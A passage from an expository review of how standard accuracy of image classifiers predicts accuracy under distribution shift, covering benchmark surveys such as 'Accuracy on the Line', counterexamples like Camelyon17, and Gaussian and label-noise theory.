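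Their results for pretraining on ImageNet-21K depend on the architecture. Among 14 convolutional networks, the larger dataset is associated with a higher score on ImageNet-C (0.71 versus 0.67) but no change on renditions and sketches (0.60). This matches what Basart and colleagues found, although the ImageNet-C difference is not statistically significant. Among 16 Transformers (networks built around self-attention), both scores rise, from 0.69 to 0.75 on ImageNet-C and from 0.61 to 0.69 on renditions and sketches. The minus that pretraining received on ImageNet-R may therefore be due to the convolutional architecture rather than to pretraining itself.

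Something similar may hold for self-attention. Hesse and colleagues compare convolutional networks with Transformers of similar size. Both groups average 0.81 in standard accuracy, but the Transformers score higher on corruptions (0.69 against 0.62) and on renditions and sketches (0.62 against 0.54). They advise caution about this comparison because the two groups also differ in ways they could not control. Adding an attention module to a ResNet-50 barely changed its performance on ImageNet-R.

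With Transformers, then, the table of signs would probably have had more pluses in the ImageNet-R column, making the ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R results look more alike. In other comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, the two scores still change differently. Semi-supervised training, which adds unlabelled images, goes with a fall from 0.58 to 0.45 on corruptions and no change on renditions and sketches (0.59). Adversarial training goes with a lower score on corruptions (0.62 against 0.66) and a higher one on renditions and sketches (0.63 against 0.60), though neither difference is statistically significant. The higher score on renditions and sketches is also partly an effect of dividing by standard accuracy, which adversarial training lowers from 0.82 to 0.74. Multiplying the average scores by average standard accuracy gives a shifted accuracy of roughly 0.47 with adversarial training and 0.49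 without it.

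## Surveys of many models: how far standard accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

On ImageNet-R, the error rates of four networks with almost the same standard accuracy differed by about four percentage points. A case like this refutes the strict form of claim (b), but it does not show how often, or by how much, predictions from standard accuracy are wrong. To measure this, researchers plot the standard and shifted accuracy of many models and calculate how far the points lie from a common line. On many shifts the points lie very close to the line, which is the strongest evidence that standard accuracy is the one number that matters.

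### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They included 78 standard models that define their baseline, 86 with a robustness intervention such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. These published counts add up to 194, not 204.

Seven of the conditions are natural shifts. Four of these replace the ordinary test images with images from another source: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For the standard models, the straight-line fit on the logit scale has an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit on YTBB-Robust to the poor match between its categories and ImageNet's. The two video sets are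 also small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images.

These r² values cover only the standard models, but most of the models with interventions also had little or no effective robustness on these four shifts. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has a ρ of 2.1 points, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images have 1.5, and EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million images collected by Google, has 1.1. EfficientNet-L2 loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the line predicts a loss of 8.6, a difference barely larger than sampling error. Extra data does not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images has a ρ of −0.23.

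Taori and colleagues also tried training on less data, using random subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the original. The models became less accurate on both the ordinary images and ImageNetV2, but they stayed on the line. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125 had the same result. Within one source of images, the amount of data therefore seems to determine a model's position on the line, but not whether it is on the line.

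Two further tests use the video collections but credit a model for a frame only if it also classifies the neighbouring frames correctly, in a window of 20. Adversarially trained models do better on these tests than the line predicts, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This contradicts claim (b), but it is of little practical help because, among ResNet-50s, ordinary networks still score higher on average. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s have an average relative robustness τ of −8.5 and −0.7 points, respectively.

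The seventh natural shift is ImageNet-A, whose baseline bends sharply. This is consistent with claim (b), which does not require a straight line. On the other dataset shifts, newer models close the gap slowly, whereas on ImageNet-A they close it quickly once they are past the bend. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering images against one model does not necessarily produce a harder shift.

ImageNet-R appeared while this survey was under way, and Taori and colleagues cover it in an appendix. Departures from the line on ImageNet-R are about ten times as large. The best model trained on extra data has a ρ of 29.1 points, and DeepAugment with AugMix has 11.2. One adversarially trained network with added noise-removing layers has a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7, so it is more accurate on ImageNet-R than its ordinary counterpart. Taori and colleagues say ImageNet-R broadly follows the trends of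 the other dataset shifts, because models with extra data again come first. But their general conclusion, that interventions offer little to no improvement on natural shifts, would have been harder to state if ImageNet-R had been among the original seven.

### The same pattern on other datasets

The ImageNet survey mostly used models that other people had trained. For *Accuracy on the Line*, researchers trained more than 3,000 models themselves. They chose a training set and a shifted test set with the same labels, then trained many models on the training set, varying the architecture, optimisation method, random seed and amount of data. They plotted each model's standard accuracy against its accuracy under shift on probit axes. The models included convolutional networks, Transformers, and much older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, which labels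 an image according to the most similar training images.

They used five training sets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), ImageNet, FMoW (satellite images), iWildCam (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras), and YCB-Objects (computer-rendered objects whose orientation the model has to estimate). The table gives the R² of each fit.

| Training set | Shifted test set | What changes | Models | R² |
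|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | repeated collection | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | repeated collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | another benchmark's images | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | artificial brightening | 519 | 0.940 |
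| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | repeated collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | re-rendered objects | lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | later years, worst region | time and place | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | location | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | location | 63 | 0.536 |

The fits are very close in all but the last two rows. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, the researchers also varied model size and training settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. In each case the models moved along the line, with an R² of 0.99. The same experiments on CINIC-10, artificial fog, YCB-Objects and FMoW gave the same result. Even nearest-neighbour models, which work very differently from deep networks, lie on the same line as them.

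*Accuracy on the Line* turns the regularity into a conjecture about each model f:

|acc₂(f) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc₁(f)) + b)| ≤ 0.01,

where a is the slope and b the intercept for the shift in question. This is claim (b) with a tolerance of one percentage point. The conjecture covers only particular shifts, such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and only models trained in the usual way, by minimising the average error on the original training set.

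Some restriction on the models is necessary because a model can leave the line trivially. Suppose a model on the ImageNetV2 line given earlier has a standard accuracy of 80% and a shifted accuracy of 68.6%. If it answers at random for half of the images, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 34%. The line predicts only 24% shifted accuracy at 40% standard accuracy, so ρ is now about 10 points, although the model is far worse. The paper therefore suggests that a stronger conjecture might hold for all "useful" models trained only on the original data, but leaves open how to define useful.

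### Where the line fails

*Accuracy on the Line* also reports several shifts where standard accuracy is a much weaker predictor of accuracy under shift. The clearest example is Camelyon17, where the model decides whether a small patch in a tissue image from a breast cancer patient contains a tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images, and its images differ mainly in how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue.

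Models with a standard accuracy of 95% range from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital, where guessing between the two possible answers would achieve 50%. Someone choosing among these models by standard accuracy could therefore end up with one that does no better than guessing. The differences remain after averaging each model over ten training runs, so they are not just luck in a single run. Pretraining on ImageNet does not tighten the relation between standard accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduces the spread considerably but does not remove it.

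Part of the spread may come from the test set. Patches from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so they may contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated patches. The researchers simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from altered copies of a few images. Accuracy under shift then varied much more between models, and the effect was substantially stronger than when they built the training set the same way. The problem would remain for a hospital that wants to use a classifier, because its own patients' slides will resemble one another too.

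Another exception is Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. R² is only 0.44 when the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but it rises to 0.93 when the noise has the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, as the paper's mathematical model predicts. All the corruptions in ImageNet-C give more linear trends than their CIFAR-10 counterparts, and the paper doesn't explain why.

On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. The strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, also seems to change the relation. This shift therefore has no single baseline β, and ρ depends on which group of models is used to set the baseline. The researchers conjecture that training on ImageNet's varied photographs helps a model handle unfamiliar viewpoints, and therefore new wildlife cameras. Satellite images are all taken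 from above, which might explain why pretrained models and models trained from scratch share a line on FMoW. The two groups also share a line on CIFAR-10.2 if the pretrained models are trained further on CIFAR-10. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without that further training follow a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets.

### What a good fit leaves undecided

If the line held everywhere, standard accuracy would rank the models, and there would be no separate property of robustness to score. Standard accuracy still would not be enough to predict performance under a new shift, because each shift has its own slope and intercept, which are not known in advance. A given gain in standard accuracy raises accuracy at least seven times as much on ImageNet-A, above the bend, as on ImageNetV2, so two models that are nearly equal under one shift may be far apart under another.

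A high R² also depends on which models are in the sample. R² is 1 minus the variance around the line divided by the total variance, so it rises when the sample includes very weak and very strong models, even if the scatter around the line stays the same. Imagine a group of models whose shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. An R² of 0.95 then leaves a standard deviation of 10 × √0.05, or about 2.2 points, around the line, and an R² of 0.83 leaves 4.1. Now keep only the best models, whose shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of, say, 3 points. If the scatter is still 2.2 points, R² drops to 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. (The published fits use stretched scales, so this is only a rough guide.)

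People choosing a classifier usually compare a few strong candidates with similar standard accuracy, so they care about the scatter that a survey treats as small. Even under the conjecture's one-point tolerance, two models with equal standard accuracy could differ by two points under shift, a difference of 20,000 mistakes per million images.

### 3,000 similar Transformers

The OoD-ViT-NAS benchmark comes close to testing that situation. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared 3,000 vision Transformers on eight ImageNet-based test sets. Training so many networks separately would take too much computation, so they drew 1,000 at random from each of three existing "supernets", large networks from which smaller ones can be cut with their parameters already trained. The Transformers vary in depth, number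 of attention heads, size of internal layers and embedding dimension (the length of the list of numbers that represents each piece of the image).

Standard accuracy hardly varies among them. The best and worst Transformers differ by 1.06 points in the smallest of the three groups, 2.25 in the middle one and 0.56 in the largest. On ImageNet-D, a set of images generated by Stable Diffusion, the gaps are 9.79, 9.65 and 7.99 points. The widest gap on any shift is 11.85 points.

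Wide ranges alone do not contradict claim (b), since a steep baseline could produce them, but a change in the order of the models would count against it. Ho and colleagues compare the rankings with Kendall's τ (unrelated to relative robustness), which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They report that the rank correlation between standard and shifted accuracy is highest on ImageNet-P, whose distortions are mild, and relatively low on the other seven test sets. They also found that the Transformers with the best standard accuracy for their size are generally not the best under shift.

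Their figures for model size are a further check. If the Transformers ranked in the same order on standard and shifted accuracy, parameter count would have the same rank correlation with both. The averages over the three groups are as follows.

| Test set | Kendall's τ between number of parameters and performance |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard) | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.48 |
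| ImageNet-P | 0.45 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.43 |
| Stylized ImageNet (repainted images) | 0.39 |
| ImageNet-O (detecting images of unknown classes) | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-D | −0.08 |

If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.46 means that the larger of two Transformers is more accurate in 73% of pairs. The figure is about 80% on ImageNet-A but only 46% on ImageNet-D. The three groups differ a lot, so the smaller contrasts in the table mean little. The contrast between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D is large enough to take seriously, although ImageNet-D is an unusual test. It contains only the generated images that were hardest for models, and some of these are distorted or show an object in an impossible place.

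This benchmark may understate how well standard accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. Its 1,000 models lie within 0.56 points of one another, so sampling error on 50,000 test images is enough to change much of their order, and no second ranking could agree with it closely. The models are also not independent, because networks cut from the same supernet share parameters. The low correlations are therefore compatible with the close linear fits in the earlier surveys. Standard accuracy can distinguish an old network from a modern one under most shifts but still be a poor guide for choosing between two modern ones.

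Embedding dimension seems to explain some of the scatter. In the middle group, shifted accuracy forms two clusters. Most Transformers with an embedding dimension of 320 are in the lower cluster, while those with 384 or 448 tend to be in the upper one. Ho and colleagues then trained a few networks separately on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Raising the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 increased accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding four layers reduced it to 37.8%. Their table lists no standard accuracies for these networks, so the wider network might be a better classifier in general.

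### When better standard accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy

In all the exceptions so far, standard accuracy predicts accuracy under shift weakly or not at all. The two can also be negatively correlated. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. Among the models derived from one network, those with higher standard accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. This pattern appeared for nearly all ten networks, but standard accuracy varied so little that the pattern is sometimes visible only in enlarged plots.

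To cover a wider range, they repeated the retraining with 24 copies of the last layer at a time and a penalty for copies that rely on the same features. The quantity to minimise was

L = L_classification + λ · L_diversity,

with λ set to 10. The second term takes each pair of copies, computes how each copy's output responds to small changes in the features, and adds up the dot products of these responses over all training images. It is low when the copies respond to different features. In the resulting plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rises with standard accuracy and then falls, so the best models for that hospital are not the ones with the highest standard accuracy.

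Teney and colleagues argue that earlier surveys missed such patterns because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with similar standard accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had published such a plot in a large 2022 survey and reported no trade-off between the two accuracies. Any study that first tunes its models for standard accuracy has a related problem, because the tuning discards the models that would reveal a trade-off.

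Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets using only common training methods, recording standard accuracy and accuracy under shift after every pass through the training data. On four of them, accuracy under shift tended to fall as standard accuracy rose, to varying degrees. One of the four is Waterbirds, where most training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A model can improve its standard accuracy by using the background, but it then fails on a waterbird photographed on land. Teney and colleagues also cite a study by Kaplun and colleagues, which identified a subset of CIFAR-like images that better classifiers get wrong more often. An overall average could hide this failure.

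This evidence corrects the surveys without overturning them. Camelyon17 was already an exception in *Accuracy on the Line*, and nobody has shown that shifted accuracy falls as standard accuracy rises on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such inverse relations are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is also avoidable, since specialised methods have exceeded both the best standard accuracy and the best shifted accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments. But the two papers disagree about practice. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that developers can simplify their work by concentrating on one metric where the correlation holds, while Teney and colleagues advise tracking several because developers cannot know beforehand whether it holds.

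They also propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Mild shifts would produce a rising line, larger shifts would produce no clear line or a falling one, and under extreme shifts all models would do poorly. They call this ordering informal, and ObjectNet fits it badly, since accuracy drops by 40 points or more there, yet the standard models lie close to a rising line.

### The regularity in late 2025

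*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent, indirect test. It compares methods for predicting shifted accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of them image datasets. One method, Agreement, depends on the accuracy line. It estimates the line from how often pairs of models give the same answer on the unlabelled images, then uses it to predict each model's shifted accuracy. If the line holds, the predicted ranking of models should match the true one.

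The rank correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift (Spearman's coefficient, where 1 means identical rankings) is 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.973 on ObjectNet, 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.859 on the FMoW satellite images. It falls to 0.508 on iWildCam and 0.197 on ImageNet-A. On Camelyon17 it is −0.637, so models with higher standard accuracy tend to do worse at the new hospital. It is −0.530 on CheXpert's chest X-rays, where the test set is one group of patients on whom models do especially badly.

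Agreement between models may behave differently from their accuracy, so a low value does not prove that the accuracy line has failed. The choice of models also matters. On CIFAR-10.1, *Accuracy on the Line* reports an R² of 0.995 for 1,060 very different models, while Yu and colleagues find a rank correlation of only 0.850 for 57 models. Those 57 are all deep networks trained with default settings, so their accuracies probably lie much closer together.

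Still, the cases where standard accuracy predicts accuracy under shift, and those where it doesn't, are largely the same in 2025 as in 2021. It remains a good guide on new test sets for ImageNet, including some on which accuracy drops steeply, but a poor one on images from wildlife cameras. The model with higher standard accuracy can also be the less accurate one at a new hospital.

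## Theory: when one accuracy fixes another, and when it cannot

The surveys show that standard accuracy predicts accuracy closely on some shifted test sets and poorly on others, but they don't explain why. A mathematical model can provide a reason because it specifies both how a shift changes the images and what each classifier relies on.

Without assumptions about the shift, very little follows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a classifier can be right about all the training data and behave arbitrarily on images of a kind that the data never contained. Classical guarantees therefore depend on how far apart the two distributions are. They have the form

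|acc₁(f) − acc₂(f)| ≤ d(P₁, P₂),

where d is a distance such as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% standard accuracy may have any shifted accuracy from 60% to 100%. As *Accuracy on the Line* notes, bounds like this make shifted accuracy predictable only when it is nearly equal to standard accuracy. In the surveys it is often predictable and much lower.

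### A model with an exact line

Suppose each image belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and is described by a list of numerical features, x. Within each class, the features follow a normal distribution, with mean μ in one class and −μ in the other. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts the sign of the weighted sum, w·x.

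The prediction is right when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw, so

acc(w) = Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ).

The fraction is a ratio of signal to noise. On the probit scale, a classifier's accuracy is simply this ratio.

Now let a shift multiply μ by a constant c and leave Σ alone, so that every feature becomes less informative in the same proportion. Then

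Φ⁻¹(acc₂(w)) = c · w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) = c · Φ⁻¹(acc₁(w)).

Every linear classifier falls on the same line, with slope c. If c is 0.7, a standard accuracy of 80% becomes 72.2% under the shift, 91% becomes 82.6% and 99% becomes 94.8%. Two classifiers with equal standard accuracy also have equal shifted accuracy, even if they rely on entirely different features. Claim (b), that standard accuracy determines shifted accuracy, is therefore exactly true for shifts of this kind.

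The difficulty model of Recht and colleagues assumes that each classifier has a single skill. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) uses an even simpler model, which mixes easy and hard images in different proportions and also describes each classifier by one number. In the Gaussian model, each classifier has as many weights as there are features, and the classifiers behave as if they had a single skill only because the shift treats all features alike.

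### Shifts in a random direction

The theorem in *Accuracy on the Line* allows for a less tidy shift. There are d features with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The shift changes the mean and the noise to

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a direction drawn at random, with length 1. For any linear classifier w chosen independently of Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

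|Φ⁻¹(acc₂(w)) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁(w))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The left side is the classifier's distance from a line of slope α/γ. Substituting the new mean into the accuracy formula shows that this distance is β/(γσ) times the size of (w/‖w‖)·Δ, which measures how closely the random direction aligns with the weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the distance is small.

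The theorem's bound depends heavily on the number of dimensions. The paper's simulation uses d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. With 95% probability, a given classifier is then within 0.14 of the line on the probit scale, so one with 91% standard accuracy has a shifted accuracy between about 79% and 86%. With 100 dimensions, the bound would be 4.3, which allows almost any shifted accuracy. In the simulation, linear classifiers follow the predicted line well, as do nearest neighbours and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

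The theorem also assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier, and *Accuracy on the Line* gives two ways this can fail. First, someone may choose the shift to hurt a particular model. In the simulation, pointing Δ against one classifier's weights clearly broke the linear trend, even though this Δ was only 3% as long as the random one. By the formula, a classifier with 91% standard accuracy would fall to about 68% under that shift, while the line predicts 83%. Second, the training data may contain information about Δ. Adding 50 or 100 examples from a distribution related to the shifted one raised shifted accuracy and lowered standard accuracy, and the models trained with each amount roughly followed their own line.

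### Why Gaussian noise is an exception

The Gaussian model offers an explanation for the poor linear fit on CIFAR-10 images with independent noise. Adding independent noise of variance s² to every feature changes the covariance from Σ to Σ + s²I, where I is the identity matrix, and leaves the means alone. The formula then gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂(w)) = Φ⁻¹(acc₁(w)) / √(1 + s²‖w‖² / wᵀΣw).

The square root is the same for every classifier only if Σ is a multiple of the identity, which means all features vary equally and independently. Otherwise the loss is greatest for classifiers that put large weights on features with little natural variation.

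In the paper's simulation of this case, 490 features have a variance of 1/2 and ten have a variance of 1/200. Adding noise with a variance of 1/8 raises the variance of the 490 features by a quarter but multiplies the variance of the other ten by 26. A classifier with 91% standard accuracy would fall to 88% if it used only the 490 features, and to 60% if it used only the ten. Penalising large weights discourages reliance on the ten fragile features, and in the simulation the models with the strongest penalty on squared weights did best under the shift.

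Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar colours, so pixels are far from independent. Adding noise with the same covariance as the images would multiply Σ by a constant, which would keep all classifiers on one line. On CIFAR-10, the fit was much closer with such noise. This is the theory's best result, because it correctly predicted how real neural networks would behave on a new shift.

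### Two classifiers with opposite profiles

A shift can also remove the signal from some features and leave it intact in others. The following example, which is not from the literature, applies the accuracy formula to invented classifiers.

Suppose images have two independent features, labeled here as shape and texture, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Classifier A gives shape a weight of 2 and texture a weight of 1, and classifier B does the reverse. On ordinary images, both classifiers have a signal-to-noise ratio of (2 + 1)/√5 = 1.34, which gives 91.0% accuracy. If texture loses its signal, so that its mean falls to 0 but its variance stays at 1, the ratio becomes 2/√5 for A and 1/√5 for B. If shape loses its signal instead, the ratios are swapped. A third classifier, C, weighs the features equally.

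| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Texture loses its signal | Shape loses its signal | Mean of the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shape 2, texture 1) | 91.0% | 81.4% | 67.3% | 74.4% |
| B (shape 1, texture 2) | 91.0% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| C (equal weights) | 92.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

A and B have the same standard accuracy and the same mean accuracy over the two shifts. Because their standard accuracies are equal, any baseline predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. A's effective robustness is therefore 14.2 points higher than B's under one shift and 14.2 points lower under the other, which contradicts all three single-score claims. C has the highest standard accuracy and the highest mean, but A is more accurate than C when the shift makes texture useless.

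### Which shifts can share a score

The same formula shows when one extra number is enough. Suppose that every shift in some family weakens the same pattern v, to a varying degree t > 0, and may also scale the whole signal by c, so that μ′ = cμ − tv. Then

Φ⁻¹(acc₂(w)) = c · Φ⁻¹(acc₁(w)) + t · r(w), with r(w) = −w·v / √(wᵀΣw).

The number r(w) is higher for classifiers that rely less on v, and each classifier's value is the same for every shift in the family. After allowing for standard accuracy on the probit scale, r(w) ranks all the classifiers correctly on all these shifts. This is claim (c), that one further quantity is enough. For example, if texture fades by half instead of completely, A still leads B, by 86.8% to 81.4%.

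If a family of shifts weakens several unrelated patterns, in proportions that vary from shift to shift, each pattern may need its own r(w). A classifier's reliance on texture need not be related to its reliance on background or viewpoint. One example is Basart's suggestion that augmentation reduces reliance on texture, and so helps with embroidery but not with French shopfronts.

The theory therefore justifies a single score within a family of shifts that affect the features models use in similar ways, but it doesn't extend that score to other families. The training data also may not reveal which patterns will weaken. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if a misleading feature has the same correlation with the label in every training environment, nothing in the data shows that the feature is unstable.

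### Lines without normal distributions

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions or linear classifiers. Its explanation needs two conditions. Models must be nearly ordered, meaning that a more accurate model gets right almost everything that a less accurate one gets right. The shift must also be small, in the sense that no pattern of right and wrong answers among three models becomes much more or less common. (The cases where all three are right or all three are wrong don't matter, because they move all three accuracies equally.)

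The paper checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. For 76% of pairs, this happened on fewer than 5% of images. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, no pattern's frequency rose by more than 38% of its original value plus 0.8 percentage points.

Neither perfect ordering nor a small shift is enough alone to keep models close to a line. Three perfectly ordered models with standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could have shifted accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle model would then be 20 points off the line through the other two. If models with the same standard accuracies make their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one to ImageNetV2 can put the middle model 16 points off the line. With both perfect ordering and a shift of that size, it can be at most 5.5 points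 off.

Classifiers A and B seem to meet the ordering condition about as well as real ImageNet models do. A is right and B wrong on only about 4% of ordinary images. When texture is no longer informative, this rises to about 17%, a much larger increase than the paper measured on ImageNetV2. So two models can agree on nearly all of the standard test set and still have very different robustness. The size of the shift matters most here, and it depends on the models as well as the images.

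These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a line. The models follow a line closely on CIFAR-10.1, even though some rare patterns of answers become almost three times as common there and the theorem therefore guarantees little. The paper also does not explain why models are so similar.

### How label noise can reverse the correlation

In the examples so far, higher standard accuracy is at worst uninformative about accuracy under a particular shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions under which higher standard accuracy goes with lower accuracy under shift. The main conditions are wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the class.

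Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a dog, and a model trains until it fits every label. The features that distinguish cats from dogs can't help it fit this one, so it has to give weight to some irrelevant detail of the picture. Such weights may do little harm on ordinary test images, but if a shift changes the irrelevant details, the predictions change too. A larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels, and fitting them can require more irrelevant features, even as the extra data improve the model's use of the relevant ones.

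The theorem concerns a linear classifier on data that the signal features alone could classify perfectly, with a shift that changes only the nuisance features. It makes three assumptions about the trained classifier:

- The weights on the m nuisance features it uses all have a size between τ and M.
- The average shift pushes against those weights, with a strength of at least γ.
- Images on the positive side of the boundary are not too far from it: their largest score, C, is at most τγm.

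If the shifts of the individual features are also independent, with random variation of scale s, the probability that an image on the positive side crosses the boundary is at least

1 − exp( −m(τγ − C/m)² / (2s²M²) ).

For a given C, this bound increases with the number of nuisance features. It covers only one side of the boundary, because a shift that moves positive images across the boundary moves negative images further from it. Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of shifts in both directions. Separately, they show that fitting noisy labels can produce large nuisance weights in one type of linear model.

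The assumption about the shift's direction is the most demanding. In the theorem from *Accuracy on the Line*, a random shift is almost perpendicular to the weights, and the correlation stays positive. Sanyal and colleagues argue that shifts are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular in practice and that a slight misalignment is enough to reverse the correlation. But in their simulation, the correlation is inverse when the shift is within 45° of directly opposing the weights, and it gradually becomes positive as the angle approaches 90°.

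That simulation has one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. More training data raised both standard and shifted accuracy when the labels were clean, but with noisy labels it raised standard accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues chose the average shift to oppose each trained classifier's own weights, so every classifier faced a different shifted distribution. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but it is closer to an adversarial attack than to a comparison of models on a common test set.

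The experiments with images do use common test sets. In the simpler experiment, networks decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's colour is correlated with the label in training, but much less so in the shifted test set. The networks fit all the training labels, including any wrong ones. When few labels are wrong, standard and shifted accuracy rise together, but when many are wrong, one falls as the other rises.

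The more realistic experiment uses satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site matches a particular region of the world, so a network can partly rely on the region to classify the site. The shifted test set is the dataset's original test set, whose images were taken at later dates. Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks and got the following results.

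| Training data | Does the network fit every label? | Standard and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Site linked to region, correct labels | yes | positively correlated |
| Site linked to region, 50% label noise | yes | negatively correlated |
| Site linked to region, 50% label noise | no | positively correlated, but less strongly |
| No link to region, noisy labels | yes | almost uncorrelated |

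In this experiment, the negative correlation appeared only when both wrong labels and the misleading link to region were present, and it disappeared when training stopped before the network had fitted every label. The link to region may supply the opposing direction that the theorem needs. All the networks learn to use region in the same way, so they all do worse on a test set without the link. Wrong labels alone seem to have been enough to destroy the usual positive correlation. Label noise of 50% is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

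Yu and colleagues provide some independent evidence about misleading links between an attribute and the class. They found that methods for predicting accuracy under shift without labels fail on datasets where the two are strongly correlated. They then tested a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, treating each class as a subpopulation, with no such link. There the methods no longer failed, and the average rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79.

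A falling line is compatible with claim (b), because standard accuracy would still determine shifted accuracy. But if the same models followed a rising line on another shift, the best model on one shifted test set would be the worst on the other. That would rule out claim (a), that one shifted test set can stand in for all the others.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier, applied to features that the earlier layers compute. The Gaussian formula can therefore describe networks that share those earlier layers, as long as the features are roughly normal within each class. Teney and colleagues studied a similar case on the tumour slides, where they retrained only the last layer. Networks with different earlier layers have different features, each with its own μ and Σ, and the theory does not imply that a shift scales all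 of them by the same constant. The formula also assumes two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.

These differences limit the theorems that guarantee a line more than they limit the counterexample. A deep network can compute the same functions as classifiers A and B, so no general theorem can guarantee a single score for all deep networks. A single score might still be enough for the networks people actually train, if training on similar data leads them to rely on similar features, but only measurements can show whether it is. *Accuracy on the Line* acknowledges that neither its own model nor those by Recht and colleagues can predict which real datasets will produce a line, and that the Gaussian model does not explain precisely why fog on CIFAR-10 images produces one and independent noise does not.

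## Artificial against natural shifts: whether one can stand in for the other

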